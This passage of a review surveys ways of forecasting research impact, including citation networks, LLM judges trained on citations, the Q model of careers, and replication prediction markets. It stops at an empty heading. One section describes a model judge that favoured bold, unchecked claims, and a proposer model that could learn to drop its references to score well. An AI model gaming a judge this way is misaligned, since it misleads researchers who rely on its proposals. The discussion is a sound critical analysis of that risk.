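In *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) forecast citations for combinations of ideas that no paper has yet explored. They collected about 38,000 concepts from optics and quantum physics and linked two concepts whenever a paper's title or abstract mentioned both. They then trained a neural network on pairs that had no link in 2016 to predict which would pass a given number of citations by 2019. Its inputs were 141 features, such as each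 concept's number of links and recent citations. They tested the network on pairs that had no link in 2019, comparing its predictions with the pairs' citations by 2022.

Gu and Krenn report the AUC, the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5, and the network scored above 0.9 for most citation thresholds. But most pairs of concepts never appear in a paper together, and the average pair in the test had only 0.029 citations. The network could therefore score very well just by predicting which pairs researchers would study at all.

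Gu and Krenn ran a harder test, limited to pairs that researchers later combined. The network had to separate pairs with at least 100 citations from those with five or fewer, and its AUC fell to about 0.67. That is modest for a test that leaves out all the cases in between. When the network ranked 694 million unexplored pairs in 2023, it ranked renewable energy with cancer cells highest, which Gu and Krenn call a very high-risk bet.

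Other forecasters work from a finished paper on the day it appears. *LLM4Impact* (Cao, Flicke and colleagues, 2026) combined the text of two million papers with the network of authors, venues and references around each one at publication. Its error in predicting five-year citations was 10% lower than the best competing method's, and 7% lower for papers from years after the training period. Language models without special training did worst. In an accompanying demonstration, users can change a paper's authors or venue and see how the forecast changes. It is sensible to use such information to forecast citations, but a good judge of research would give the same idea the same rating whoever had it.

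### *TastyBench*

*TastyBench* removes most of these cues by showing the judge only a short description of an idea. Its criterion is citation velocity, the slope of a line fitted to a paper's cumulative citations over the first 15 months. The team collected 200 papers with at least 20 citations each, all from early 2024 and on reinforcement learning (training by reward) for language models. They kept the 38 that proposed algorithms for improving maths, coding or reasoning.

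A language model then condensed each abstract into a paragraph about the technical approach, leaving out the results. The model under test saw two of these paragraphs at a time and recommended one project. The team used these choices to give each paper an Elo rating, as in chess, and correlated the resulting ranking with the ranking by citation velocity.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about equally badly. In case the models were judging something more important than citations, the team also tried a prompt saying that only citation velocity mattered, and another that simply asked for a prediction. Neither helped. For the 25 papers with suitable full texts, the team tried summaries of 300–400 words, which didn't help much either.

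Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 when it could read each paper's whole introduction and methods section, which often discuss the results. The team treats this score as a rough lower bound for superhuman judgment, but it is uncertain. Even with all 38 papers, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.25 to 0.72.

The team had no human scores for comparison. They are confident that the models don't have superhuman taste, but decline to say that the models' taste is clearly worse than people's. When a commenter asked whether a human researcher could do well on the test, the team agreed that the missing baseline was a key weakness of any stronger conclusion. Even the claim that the models aren't superhuman is hard to defend without a baseline, because experts might do just as badly on one-paragraph descriptions. All three models are also more than a year old.

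### Training a judge on citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model can learn to make these forecasts. They define a paper's impact as its expected total citations over all future years, but in practice they use its citation count on a particular date.

They began with 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv by the end of 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same time, and kept a pair if one paper had at least 8 more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. For example, a paper with 30 citations could be paired with one that had 20, but not with one that had 25. This gave 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

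They then trained several language models as judges, using reinforcement learning. The model takes the two papers' titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper will have more citations. During training, it makes eight attempts at each pair. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the training makes the reasoning that led to right answers more likely. In one example, a trained judge compared a paper on a new optimisation algorithm with one, posted a week later, on a method for generating training data. It correctly chose the algorithm paper, partly on the grounds that methods for generating data go out of date quickly.

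In the tests, an answer counts only if the judge picks the right paper in both orders. A model that flipped a coin each time would therefore score 25% instead of 50%, and one that always chose the first paper would score zero. This inflates some of the gains. The smallest model went from 5.3% to 61.9%, and much of that is probably from learning to answer consistently. Two newer models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, give a fairer picture. The table shows their accuracy in per cent before and after training:

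| Test | 4B model: before / after | 30B model: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from the training period | 58.1 / 77.3 | 69.7 / 82.7 |
| Papers from 2025 | 64.7 / 80.9 | 71.7 / 83.1 |
| Mathematics, after training on computer science only | 71.1 / 77.9 | 79.9 / 83.3 |
| Physics, after training on computer science only | 51.8 / 60.6 | 64.4 / 70.9 |
| Biology preprints | 53.1 / 56.3 | 65.0 / 70.6 |
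| ICLR review scores instead of citations | 65.3 / 79.4 | 76.8 / 88.5 |
| Online attention instead of citations | 70.5 / 82.6 | 78.1 / 86.3 |

The result for later years is the most convincing. The gains persist for papers posted between September and December 2025, after the release of the models that Tong and colleagues started from, so contamination can't explain them. On those papers the 4B model improved from 68.6% to 80.4% and the 30B model from 69.6% to 81.4%. The skill also carries over to unseen fields, but less well. In biology, the larger model got nine more of the 160 pairs right after training.

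The high scores on ICLR reviews are due in large part to easy pairs. Tong and colleagues dropped papers on which reviewers disagreed or lacked confidence, then used only the best-rated and worst-rated tenths from each year. The median gap in ratings was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. Some transfer was likely anyway, since *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found correlations of just over 0.4 between ICLR reviewers' scores and later citations.

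GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without special training, 1.1 percentage points below the trained 30B judge. The test differs from *TastyBench* in at least two important ways, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the failures there.

First, Tong and colleagues' main test includes only pairs whose citation counts differ by at least 32 and by at least half of the higher count. If forecasts and outcomes follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5, a judge gets about 67% of random pairs right, but about 79% of pairs whose outcomes are two standard deviations apart. An accuracy of about 80% on pairs with large gaps may therefore reflect only a moderate correlation.

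Second, the judge reads complete abstracts, which usually report how well the method worked, and that makes the choice easier. *TastyBench* removed the results.

An outside test supports the more modest reading. *FAME* (Ding, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used 3,200 papers from three fast-moving areas of computer science and measured impact by combining citations with software popularity and online attention. Predictions from general models such as GPT-5.2 mostly had rank correlations below 0.25 with this measure. Tong and colleagues' 4B judge was steadier, but scored well below the paper's own system, which reached about 0.5. That system had an advantage because it learned from the final impact figures of older papers, which a real forecaster would not yet have had.

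### Using the judge as a reward

Tong and colleagues next used the 4B judge to train a second model that proposes ideas. This model reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes titles and abstracts for eight follow-ups. The judge compares all 28 pairs of follow-ups, and each one's reward is the share of its seven comparisons it wins. Training used 4,000 papers from January to July 2025 as starting points. The tests used 200 other papers from those months and 200 from August to December.

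GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro then voted on which of two ideas would get more citations. The trained 30B model's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time for the earlier papers and 83.0% for the later ones. But Tong and colleagues also trained a version using a judge not trained on citations, and its ideas won 73.0% and 70.5% of the time. So most of the improvement over 50% didn't require citation data.

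The trained model won 54.2% of the time on average against ideas from the three voting models, up from 30.3% before training on the earlier papers. It still lost to Gemini 3 Pro more often than it won.

Nobody carried out any of these ideas, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the votes may not reflect the ideas' real impact. They defend the voting by noting that the same three models together picked the more cited paper in 84.4% of pairs from their citation benchmark. But those pairs were real papers, most of them with results, and they weren't written by a model trained to score well with a similar judge.

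### The case against citations

The most common complaint about citations is that they reflect visibility, since a famous laboratory gets more of them for the same work. *TastyBench* warns that citation velocity may partly measure access to computing power or the authors' prestige. Tong and colleagues tested this with 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor, came out in the same quarter and belonged to the same subfields. Training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points, both on these pairs and in a separate test for the effect of topic.

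These controls rule out the simplest explanations, namely that the judge has learned to recognise well-known groups, or to prefer older papers and bigger fields. They don't cover everything that makes a paper visible. For example, two papers by the same professor can have very different co-authors, and one may come with free software and a publicity campaign.

The effect of fashion is harder to exclude. Tong and colleagues' topic test used 245 pairs of papers with similar titles and abstracts, as measured by a text-embedding model. This controls for broad topic, but one paper in a pair may still use a more fashionable method. Ding and colleagues' results suggest that fashion matters a lot. Their system scores a paper by how closely it follows the direction in which its topic is already moving, and it beat every other forecaster they tried.

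Matching papers by subfield stops the judge from winning by favouring crowded fields. But it also prevents the test from measuring whether a model would choose the right field to work in, which is often the most important strategic decision a researcher makes.

Another objection is that citations arrive too late, or that early ones mislead. Wang and colleagues found that early and long-term citations correlate for most papers, but not for the discoveries that eventually become the most cited. Their model can't predict a revival like that of Erdős and Rényi's work, whose citations rose sharply four decades after publication, when network science emerged. In Tong and colleagues' test on 2025 papers, the papers had between about seven and nineteen months to collect citations. Matching papers by date makes the comparison fair without making early citations a better guide to lasting value. Tong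 and colleagues accept this and suggest modelling how citations develop over time.

A worse problem is that every one of these datasets counts good work as a failure if it stays neglected, and a model trained on them learns to avoid similar work. None of the controls addresses this. Weis and Jacobson's system found 60% of the "hidden gems", important papers that a citation threshold would have missed, but the community eventually took up those papers. Other criteria may help a little. *SciImpact* (2026) tests predictions of awards, patents and media coverage alongside citations, but these also depend on visibility.

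Citations carry some information about merit. Ding and colleagues had three people rate 300 papers for novelty, soundness and potential impact, and the average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.43 with citation counts. The raters may have recognised some of the successful papers, which would inflate the figure. If the figure is accurate and citations are the only link between forecasts and ratings, a judge whose forecasts correlate at 0.5 with citations would correlate at only about 0.2 with the ratings. Such a judge would be useful for choosing among many papers but would be far from having good taste.

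The most serious objection applies when a model trains on the forecasts. An abstract for an imaginary paper can make any claim, and a judge that reads only the abstract can't check whether it's true. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes a model judge that marked down an idea for citing earlier work that overlapped with it, and preferred bolder claims from a system that had no tools for checking them. Giving the judge access to the literature didn't solve the problem. A model trained on such a judge's scores could learn to leave out its references.

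Forecasts could also become self-fulfilling. *MIRAI* (2026) already uses a language model to score recent papers for likely impact and takes the top 5% as starting points for generating new research. If many groups did the same, those papers would gain citations partly because a model had picked them.

Tong and colleagues can't answer the gaming objection with their controls, because these test the judge on papers that weren't written to score well with it. Their comparison with an untrained judge doesn't help, since language models picked the winner there too. They suggest carrying out some of the proposed ideas in future work, which would test the ideas against something other than a model's judgment.

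## Whether researchers differ lastingly in judgment

A researcher who chose one great project may have been lucky. Measuring a person's judgment only makes sense if some people keep choosing better than others. The longest records of researchers' choices are their publication lists.

### The Q model

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. They counted each paper's citations ten years after publication and modelled that number as a product:

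citations = Q × p

Q belongs to the scientist and never changes. The other factor, p, is the potential of the project, and every scientist draws it at random from the same distribution for each new paper. The logarithms of Q and p both follow a bell curve. To estimate Q for someone with many papers, Sinatra and colleagues average the natural logarithms of the citation counts, subtract the average logarithm of p, which is 0.92 for these physicists, and undo the logarithm:

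Q = exp(average of ln(citations) − 0.92)

Four papers with 5, 10, 20 and 40 citations have an average logarithm of 2.65, so Q is exp(2.65 − 0.92), or about 5.6. A real estimate needs more papers. Because Q is based on logarithms, a single hit doesn't dominate it. If one of a scientist's 20 papers had ten times as many citations, Q would rise by only 12%. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had Q values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49.

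For any single paper, luck matters much more than Q. The variance of ln Q is 0.21 and that of ln p is 0.93, so lasting differences between scientists account for about 18% of the variation in log citations. A paper by a scientist one standard deviation above average in Q will get more citations than a paper by a scientist with average Q about 63% of the time. But the advantage adds up over a career. After 100 papers, a scientist with a Q of 1.2 can expect about 30 citations for their best paper, and one with a Q of 10 can expect about 250. Writing twice as many papers would add only seven citations to the best paper of the scientist with the lower Q.

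Sinatra and colleagues also found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to come at any point in the order of their publications, which they call the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale forced him to retire. Most physicists publish their most cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers. But Sinatra and colleagues got the same pattern when they shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers, so the timing depends only on how many papers people publish each year.

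This is some evidence against the common belief that research judgment grows with experience, because if it did, and nothing else changed, the best papers would tend to come late. But experience may improve judgment while something else declines, such as the time a senior scientist can spend on each project.

To check whether Q is constant, Sinatra and colleagues estimated it separately from the first and second halves of the careers of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers. For 95.1% of them, the two estimates differed by no more than luck would explain. The test could miss a sizable change in any one person's Q, because with 25 papers in each half, luck alone could easily make one estimate 1.7 times the other. But if large changes were common, more of the physicists would probably have had estimates that differed by more than luck would explain.

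All of these people had stayed in physics for at least two decades. Researchers who chose badly at the start may have left (another case of range restriction), so Q probably varies more among everyone who starts a doctorate.

### What Q mixes together

A scientist's Q includes any lasting skill at choosing problems, along with skill at carrying out experiments and writing them up. Read literally, the Q model attributes Q only to what scientists make of projects they pick at random, but the data can't separate this from skill at choosing projects. A scientist who always chose projects with twice the usual potential would have the same citation record as one who chose at random and got twice as much out of each project, so the formula would give both the same Q.

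Q also includes advantages that aren't skills. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that it may depend on a scientist's education, institution, gender or the size of their research community, and that the mathematics would be the same if it did. They ruled out the possibility that Q reflects a single brilliant co-author, since leaving out any one collaborator made little difference. But funding can produce lasting differences between people who started out nearly equal. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, cite a 2018 study in which applicants who narrowly won a grant received more than twice as much later funding as those who narrowly lost.

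Reputation could do the same. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (Simkin, 2021) simulated 1,000 equally talented scientists with 25 papers each. The first citations fall at random. After that, authors mostly copy citations from earlier papers, and they are more likely to copy one if the cited scientist already has many citations in total. A scientist who is lucky early therefore gets more citations for every paper. In over half of the simulations, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most cited papers. The chance of that would be about 0.2% if citations didn't depend on who wrote the paper.

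Simkin's result shows that a pattern like the one Sinatra and colleagues found could arise without talent, but it doesn't show that theirs did. Simkin accepts that merit plays some part in citations: 27% of the winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, are on a list of the 100,000 most cited scientists, compared with under 1% of mathematicians. Simkin also argues that Sinatra and colleagues miscalculated the predictions of the rival model, in which scientists don't differ. In Simkin's simulated data, correcting the mistake left the Q model ahead, but by much less.

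One way to separate a lasting trait from a run of success is to compare works that are far apart in a career. Ibrahim and Zaki did this for about 14,000 programmers who publish open-source software packages, measuring a project's impact by how many other packages came to depend on it. They calculated the correlation r between the impacts of two projects k places apart in the same person's career, and fitted this curve:

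r(k) = A + B × ρ^k

Here ρ is less than 1, so the second term fades as the projects get further apart. A, the correlation that remains however far apart they are, measures the lasting factor. In the main analysis, this factor accounted for only about a fifth of the persistence in programmers' success. The rest behaved like momentum, in which one success helps the next few. The true share may be higher, because more than half of the projects had no impact and keeping them in the data lowers the estimate.

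Physics may be different, because a boost that faded after a few papers would be unlikely to keep Q as steady as it was between the two halves of a career. But *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) describes periods in which a scientist's most successful papers cluster together, and its model fits the same differences between scientists that the Q model explains. A reputation that never fades would also pass both tests for a lasting factor. Careers therefore give good evidence that something about successful researchers persists, but little evidence that it is judgment.

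### Telling a good judge from a lucky one

Forecasts are a cleaner test because everyone can answer the same questions without a laboratory. In geopolitics, forecasting skill seems to last. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues in which "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events, stayed accurate over several years.

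It isn't clear that this carries over to predicting research results. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) analysed five studies in which 640 professional behavioural scientists predicted the results of experiments. They did no better than simple rules such as "behavioural interventions have no effect", and often did worse. But a group can do badly on average and still contain a few people who are reliably right. Finding them would require scoring the same people on many questions and checking whether those who do best on one set also do best on the next. Prices in markets where researchers bet on replications don't show this either, because each price combines many people's judgments.

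The main obstacle is the number of questions needed. Imagine a judge who picks the better of two projects 60% of the time, and compare this judge with someone who flips a coin. The table shows how often each would reach a given pass mark if the questions are independent:

| Questions | Pass mark | Coin passes | 60% judge passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 6% | 25% |
| 92 | 55 | 4% | 56% |
| 160 | 91 | 5% | 81% |
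| 400 | 232 | 0.1% | 81% |

With 20 questions, the good judge usually fails the test. With 92, the number of pairs in Baig and colleagues' benchmark of AI safety proposals, the good judge is only slightly more likely to pass than fail. The test needs about 160 questions to give the good judge a four-in-five chance of passing and someone guessing at random only a one-in-twenty chance. A researcher who made four such choices a year, each with a clear outcome, would need 40 years to make 160.

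Even 160 questions are too few to identify one good judge among 100 candidates. If the other 99 guess at random, about five of them will pass by luck, and a candidate who passes has only about a one-in-seven chance of being the good judge. With 400 questions and a pass mark of 232, that chance rises to about 90%. Related questions make luck a bigger problem. If 50 of them depend on whether the same method works, a candidate could get all 50 right with one lucky guess about the method.

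Small tests can also fail to detect real skill. Suppose each person's true success rate never changes, and the rates differ between people, with a mean of 55% and a standard deviation of five percentage points. If everyone answers two sets of 15 questions, their scores on the two sets will correlate at only about 0.13. With 150 questions in each set, the correlation would be about 0.6. A study that found little persistence over 15 questions would therefore be weak evidence that skill doesn't last.

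Tests that short are in use. In the first study of *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024), 170 people made forecasts on 15 questions about subjects such as economics and politics. They gave numerical ranges rather than yes-or-no answers, and scoring how close each forecast came gives more information per question. Citation counts similarly give more information per paper than a yes-or-no measure would. Given the variances that Sinatra and colleagues estimated, 20 papers are enough to measure Q with a reliability of about 0.8, but Q measures much besides judgment.

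### The spread among AI researchers

Forecasters of AI progress need to estimate, before records like these are available, how much more the best researchers at an AI company get out of their experiments than typical researchers do. That difference suggests how much progress would speed up if AI systems matched the best researchers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, got its first estimate by asking people.

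Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, surveyed eight friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. The median answer was 6.25 times faster, higher than the 4 that Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed beforehand. The survey's estimate of the gain from better experiment selection alone was 3.25 times. Experiment selection here means coming up with experiments, deciding which to run and interpreting the results, which together make up much of research judgment.

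The eight friends are a tiny and unrepresentative sample, and they had to imagine two companies that nobody has seen. Their answers are opinions about how much judgment varies. People who work with a celebrated colleague see that person's successes but rarely learn what an ordinary colleague would have achieved with the same projects and computing power.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite differences in salary. According to Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), the top researchers at leading AI companies earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues. But pay can exaggerate differences in judgment, because a small advantage can justify an enormous salary. If a company spends a billion dollars a year on experiments, someone who makes that spending 5% more productive is worth an extra $50 million a year.

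In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later forecast, research taste covers both strategic and tactical judgment. The project set the model so that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment they select as the median researcher does. It assumed that taste follows a lognormal distribution, as Q does. In a later survey, the answers of 12 respondents about researchers at the 90th percentile roughly fit the resulting distribution.

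The guess of 3.7 is close to the spread in Q, since a physicist at the 99.9th percentile would have a Q about 4.1 times the median. This is some reassurance that the guess isn't far off, but it can't confirm it, because Q also includes reputation and resources, and citations are not the same as progress per experiment.

Another objection is that the model treats a company's taste as the average of its researchers' tastes. In a company of 1,000, replacing three people who have a taste of 3.7 with three median researchers would then lower the company's taste by less than 1%. That seems far too little if those three decide what hundreds of others work on. The modellers meant to replace the average with something better but ran out of time. A realistic version would have to track how much computing power each person controls.

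The survey can't show how much the leaders matter, because the leaders also improve in the imaginary company where everyone is as good as the best. Respondents could have given the same answers even if a single research director's choices produced the whole gain.

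## Betting on which findings will replicate

Citation counts and career records reflect both the quality of research and the reputation of the people who did it. Replication is a cleaner criterion, because a researcher's reputation can't make an effect appear in someone else's data. To replicate a study, researchers test the same hypothesis on new data, and most projects count the replication as a success if it finds a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Judging which findings will replicate is also useful in itself, because a project that builds on a false result is usually wasted.

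### How a replication market works

In a replication market, researchers trade contracts on a study before they know how its replication turned out. A contract pays $1 if the study replicates and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose the contract costs 60 cents. A trader who thinks the study has an 80% chance of replicating expects to gain 20 cents on average by buying, while one who thinks it has a 40% chance expects to gain by selling. The price moves until buying and selling balance, so a price of 60 cents can serve, with some caveats, as a 60% forecast.

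In an ordinary auction, every buyer has to find a seller, which is hard when only a few dozen people trade on each study. None of the four main projects used one. They all used a logarithmic market scoring rule, in which a computer program always offers to buy or sell at this price:

P = exp(s/b) / (exp(s/b) + 1)

Here s is the number of contracts the program has sold minus those it has bought, and b sets how far each trade moves the price. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, set b at 100 and gave each trader 100 tokens. The opening price is 0.50 because s starts at zero.

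The price rises with every fraction of a contract bought, so buying s contracts costs b × ln((exp(s/b) + 1)/2) in total. A trader who spends 10 tokens gets 19.1 contracts at an average of 0.52 each, which raises the price to exp(0.191)/(exp(0.191) + 1), or about 0.55. The trader receives 19.1 tokens if the study replicates, a profit of 9.1, and loses all 10 if it doesn't. Spending all 100 tokens on this one study would raise the price to 0.82.

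A trader with enough tokens maximises their expected profit by buying until the price equals their own estimate, so they have an incentive to trade honestly. The program tends to lose money to well-informed traders, which is a subsidy from the organisers, but it never loses more than b × ln 2, or 69 tokens, per study.

### The first three projects

Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues ran prediction markets on whether 44 studies from three leading psychology journals would replicate (*Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, 2015). The two rounds had 47 and 45 active traders, who each had $100 to bet and couldn't trade on replications they were working on. If a price above 50% counts as a forecast of success, the markets were right about 29 of the 41 finished replications, or 71%. The traders had also estimated each study's chances in a survey beforehand,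 and their average answer was right for 23 of 40 studies, or 58%. Giving more weight to people who said they knew the topic lowered that to 50%.

Dreber and colleagues compared the markets with a coin flip, which the markets clearly beat. But 25 of the 41 replications failed, so someone who always predicted failure would have scored 61%, getting only four fewer studies right than the markets and beating the survey. Replication Index, a blog on replicability, puts the success rate of replications in social psychology at 25%. At that rate, a forecaster could score 75% by always predicting failure, without reading a single paper.

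The problem is clearer in the 2016 economics project, in which Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 laboratory experiments and 97 people bet on which results would replicate. Every final market price and every survey average was above 50%, so both methods predicted that all 18 would replicate. Eleven did, so both methods were 61% accurate, the same as always guessing success.

The order of the forecasts could still have been informative. The rank correlation with the outcomes was 0.30 for the prices and 0.52 for the survey averages, but with 18 studies neither figure is precise. In a simulation, Camerer and colleagues found that even if every price had exactly matched the study's true probability of replicating, the correlation would have averaged only about 0.25, because the prices were so close together.

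*Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2018) improved the test of whether a finding replicates. The first two projects had chosen samples large enough to detect an effect of the originally reported size about 90% of the time. But published effects tend to be exaggerated, and a real effect half as large as reported would have passed only about 37% of the time, so some of the findings that failed to replicate were probably real. In the 2018 project, teams whose first attempt failed collected more data, until they had a 90% chance of detecting an effect half the original size.

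This time 13 of 21 studies replicated, and the forecasts were much better. The rank correlation with the final outcomes was 0.84 for prices and 0.76 for survey averages. Less noise in the replication results may explain part of the improvement. One group of traders bet only on the results from the first batch of data. Their prices correlated at 0.51 with those results but at 0.78 with the final results, which they hadn't been asked to predict. This would be expected if traders were better at recognising real effects than at predicting chance variation in a particular replication, but only a few studies changed outcome between the two stages, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

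The project randomly assigned people to two groups, which also made it possible to measure reliability. The groups' average survey answers about the first batch had a rank correlation of 0.98. Individuals may still have disagreed, because averaging the answers of a hundred people, each with the 0.34 reliability of a typical journal reviewer, would also give a reliability of 0.98.

### Markets, surveys and the simplest guess

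*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined these three projects with a fourth, Many Labs 2, which repeated classic and recent psychology experiments in many laboratories. The table shows how many findings each method predicted correctly. The last column is the score for always guessing the more common outcome in that project.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Market right | Survey right | Commoner outcome |
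|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2015) | 40 | 15 | 28 (70%) | 23 (58%) | 25 (63%) |
| Economics (2016) | 18 | 11 | 11 (61%) | 11 (61%) | 11 (61%) |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 11 | 18 (75%) | 16 (67%) | 13 (54%) |
| *Nature* and *Science* (2018) | 21 | 13 | 18 (86%) | 18 (86%) | 13 (62%) |
| All four | 103 | 50 | 75 (73%) | 68 (66%) | 62 (60%) |

The markets predicted 13 more findings correctly than the simplest guess did, and the surveys predicted six more. The simplest guess has an unfair advantage because it relies on knowing which outcome will be more common, which nobody knows in advance. Market prices and survey averages had similar correlations with the outcomes, at 0.58 and 0.56.

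Gordon and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between markets and surveys, but their test treated the two methods as if they had judged different findings. Their counts imply that the methods disagreed on 11 findings and that the market was right about nine. If the methods were equally likely to be right when they disagreed, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur about 7% of the time. The market predicted a failed replication in ten of the 11 cases, so much of its advantage seems to come from predicting failure more often.

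The markets also had a smaller average error than the surveys, 0.38 compared with 0.42, where the error is the gap between the forecast and an outcome of 0 or 1. But exaggerated forecasts can score better on this measure than accurate ones. If a study has a 70% chance of replicating, a forecast of 70% has an expected error of 0.42, while a forecast of 100% has an expected error of only 0.30. Market prices were more extreme than survey averages, which would have helped them on this measure whether or not traders knew more. The Brier score avoids this problem by squaring the error. Lower scores are better, and the expected score is 0.21 for the 70% forecast and 0.30 for the 100% forecast.

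Both methods were too optimistic. The average market price was 63%, while about 49% of the findings replicated. Of the 31 findings priced below 50%, 28 failed to replicate, but so did 25 of the 72 priced above 50%. NeurIPS reviewers were also better at identifying poor papers than good ones. In the markets, optimism explains part of this pattern, because traders who overrate nearly every finding must have strong doubts about one before its price falls below 50%.

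A much simpler method, checking the original p-value, is about as accurate as the markets. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect, so a lower p-value is stronger evidence of an effect. Findings with original p-values of 0.005 or less replicated about 74% of the time, and the others about 28%. A forecaster who predicted that only the first group would replicate would have been right about 73% of the time, the same as the markets. Market prices correlated better with the outcomes, at 0.58 compared with 0.46 for this rule, so traders probably knew something beyond the p-value.

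Later projects leave that in doubt. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), the organisers set the opening prices from p-values. Trading then made the forecasts slightly worse, lowering the share of outcomes classified correctly from 76% to 69%. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found correlations between forecasts and outcomes of 0.43 for markets and 0.26 for surveys, on classic studies of social psychology and decision making. These are small samples too. The projects show that researchers can predict replications better than chance, but nobody has shown convincingly that they can predict them much better than a simple statistical rule.

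### SCORE

The largest test so far is Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), a programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded. It began in 2019 and published its main results in 2026. According to the Center for Open Science, a US non-profit, 865 participants evaluated 3,900 claims from the social and behavioural sciences. *Nature* published the replication results in April as *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026). Teams repeated tests of 274 claims from 164 papers, and 151 of the claims (55%) replicated.

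SCORE asked both people and machines to predict such outcomes, and the people did better. The University of Virginia's *UVA-Led Global Research Team Aims to Understand What Makes Research Findings Credible* describes human experts as fairly good at it. The Center for Open Science more cautiously describes the relationship between predictions and the programme's measures of repeatability as modest for both experts and machines.

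Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report on AI systems that forecast whether claims will replicate. The systems used several methods, including simulated prediction markets and analysis of a paper's arguments. Their forecasts matched the spread of human judgments moderately well but didn't distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

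One likely reason is that the developers, who had many expert assessments but few replications, built these systems to predict the assessments. Such a system, like a model that imitates peer reviewers, can at best match the experts' shared opinion. These systems did worse than that because they did not pick up whatever allowed the experts to tell good claims from bad ones.

### Machines trained on outcomes

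The alternative is to train a model on replications themselves, as Yang, Youyou and Uzzi did in 2020 with a model that worked from the text of papers. Gordon and colleagues cite it as one of two projects in which p-values were useful to a machine learning algorithm. Any such model should therefore beat a forecast based on the p-value alone before anyone credits it with understanding the research.

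The newest results come from a public competition that the Center for Open Science launched in 2025. Teams received data from earlier replications and then gave each new claim a probability of replicating. Always answering 50% would earn a Brier score of 0.25. Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* gives these figures, based on each team's best model:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
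|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Share that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Gap in replication rate between top-rated and bottom-rated fifths | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

The forecasts were much better in round 2, when about 78% of the top-rated claims replicated, compared with 33% of the bottom-rated ones. A funder could use forecasts like these to decide which results to check first. Classification accuracy was less impressive. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports a median of 51% in round 1 and 63% in round 2, while always guessing success would have scored 52% and 55%. The typical algorithm therefore beat that baseline by about eight percentage points in round 2, while the human markets beat it by about 13 on their 103 findings. This comparison is rough because the claims were different.

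Round 3 was harder because its claims came from a different project, on health behaviour, and fewer of them replicated than in the rounds the teams had learned from. That made it a fair test of whether a method works outside its training data. Almost half the teams failed it, although luck matters a lot with 41 claims.

Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 1 Results* explains that the competition guarded against contamination by using replication outcomes that weren't public when teams made their predictions, so no model could have memorised them. Most of the original papers had been in print for years, though, so a model could still have read later criticism of them. Such criticism is a legitimate aid to forecasting, but it makes the score a poorer measure of judgment. The SCORE outcomes are now public, so they are no longer a clean test for models that train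 on 2026 data.

The published results don't identify which entries used language models, so they don't show how well such models forecast replications. Language models have done well at a related task, reanalysing a study's original data. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), a language model reached the original qualitative conclusion in 80% of the studies for which it produced an estimate. In a subset that people had also reanalysed, it did so for 95%, compared with 83% for the people. But if a false finding comes from a fluke in the data, even a perfect reanalysis would reproduce it.

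People and algorithms can also trade in the same market. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports that, with a few exceptions, these mixed markets matched or beat markets with only algorithms.

### Letting prices choose what to study

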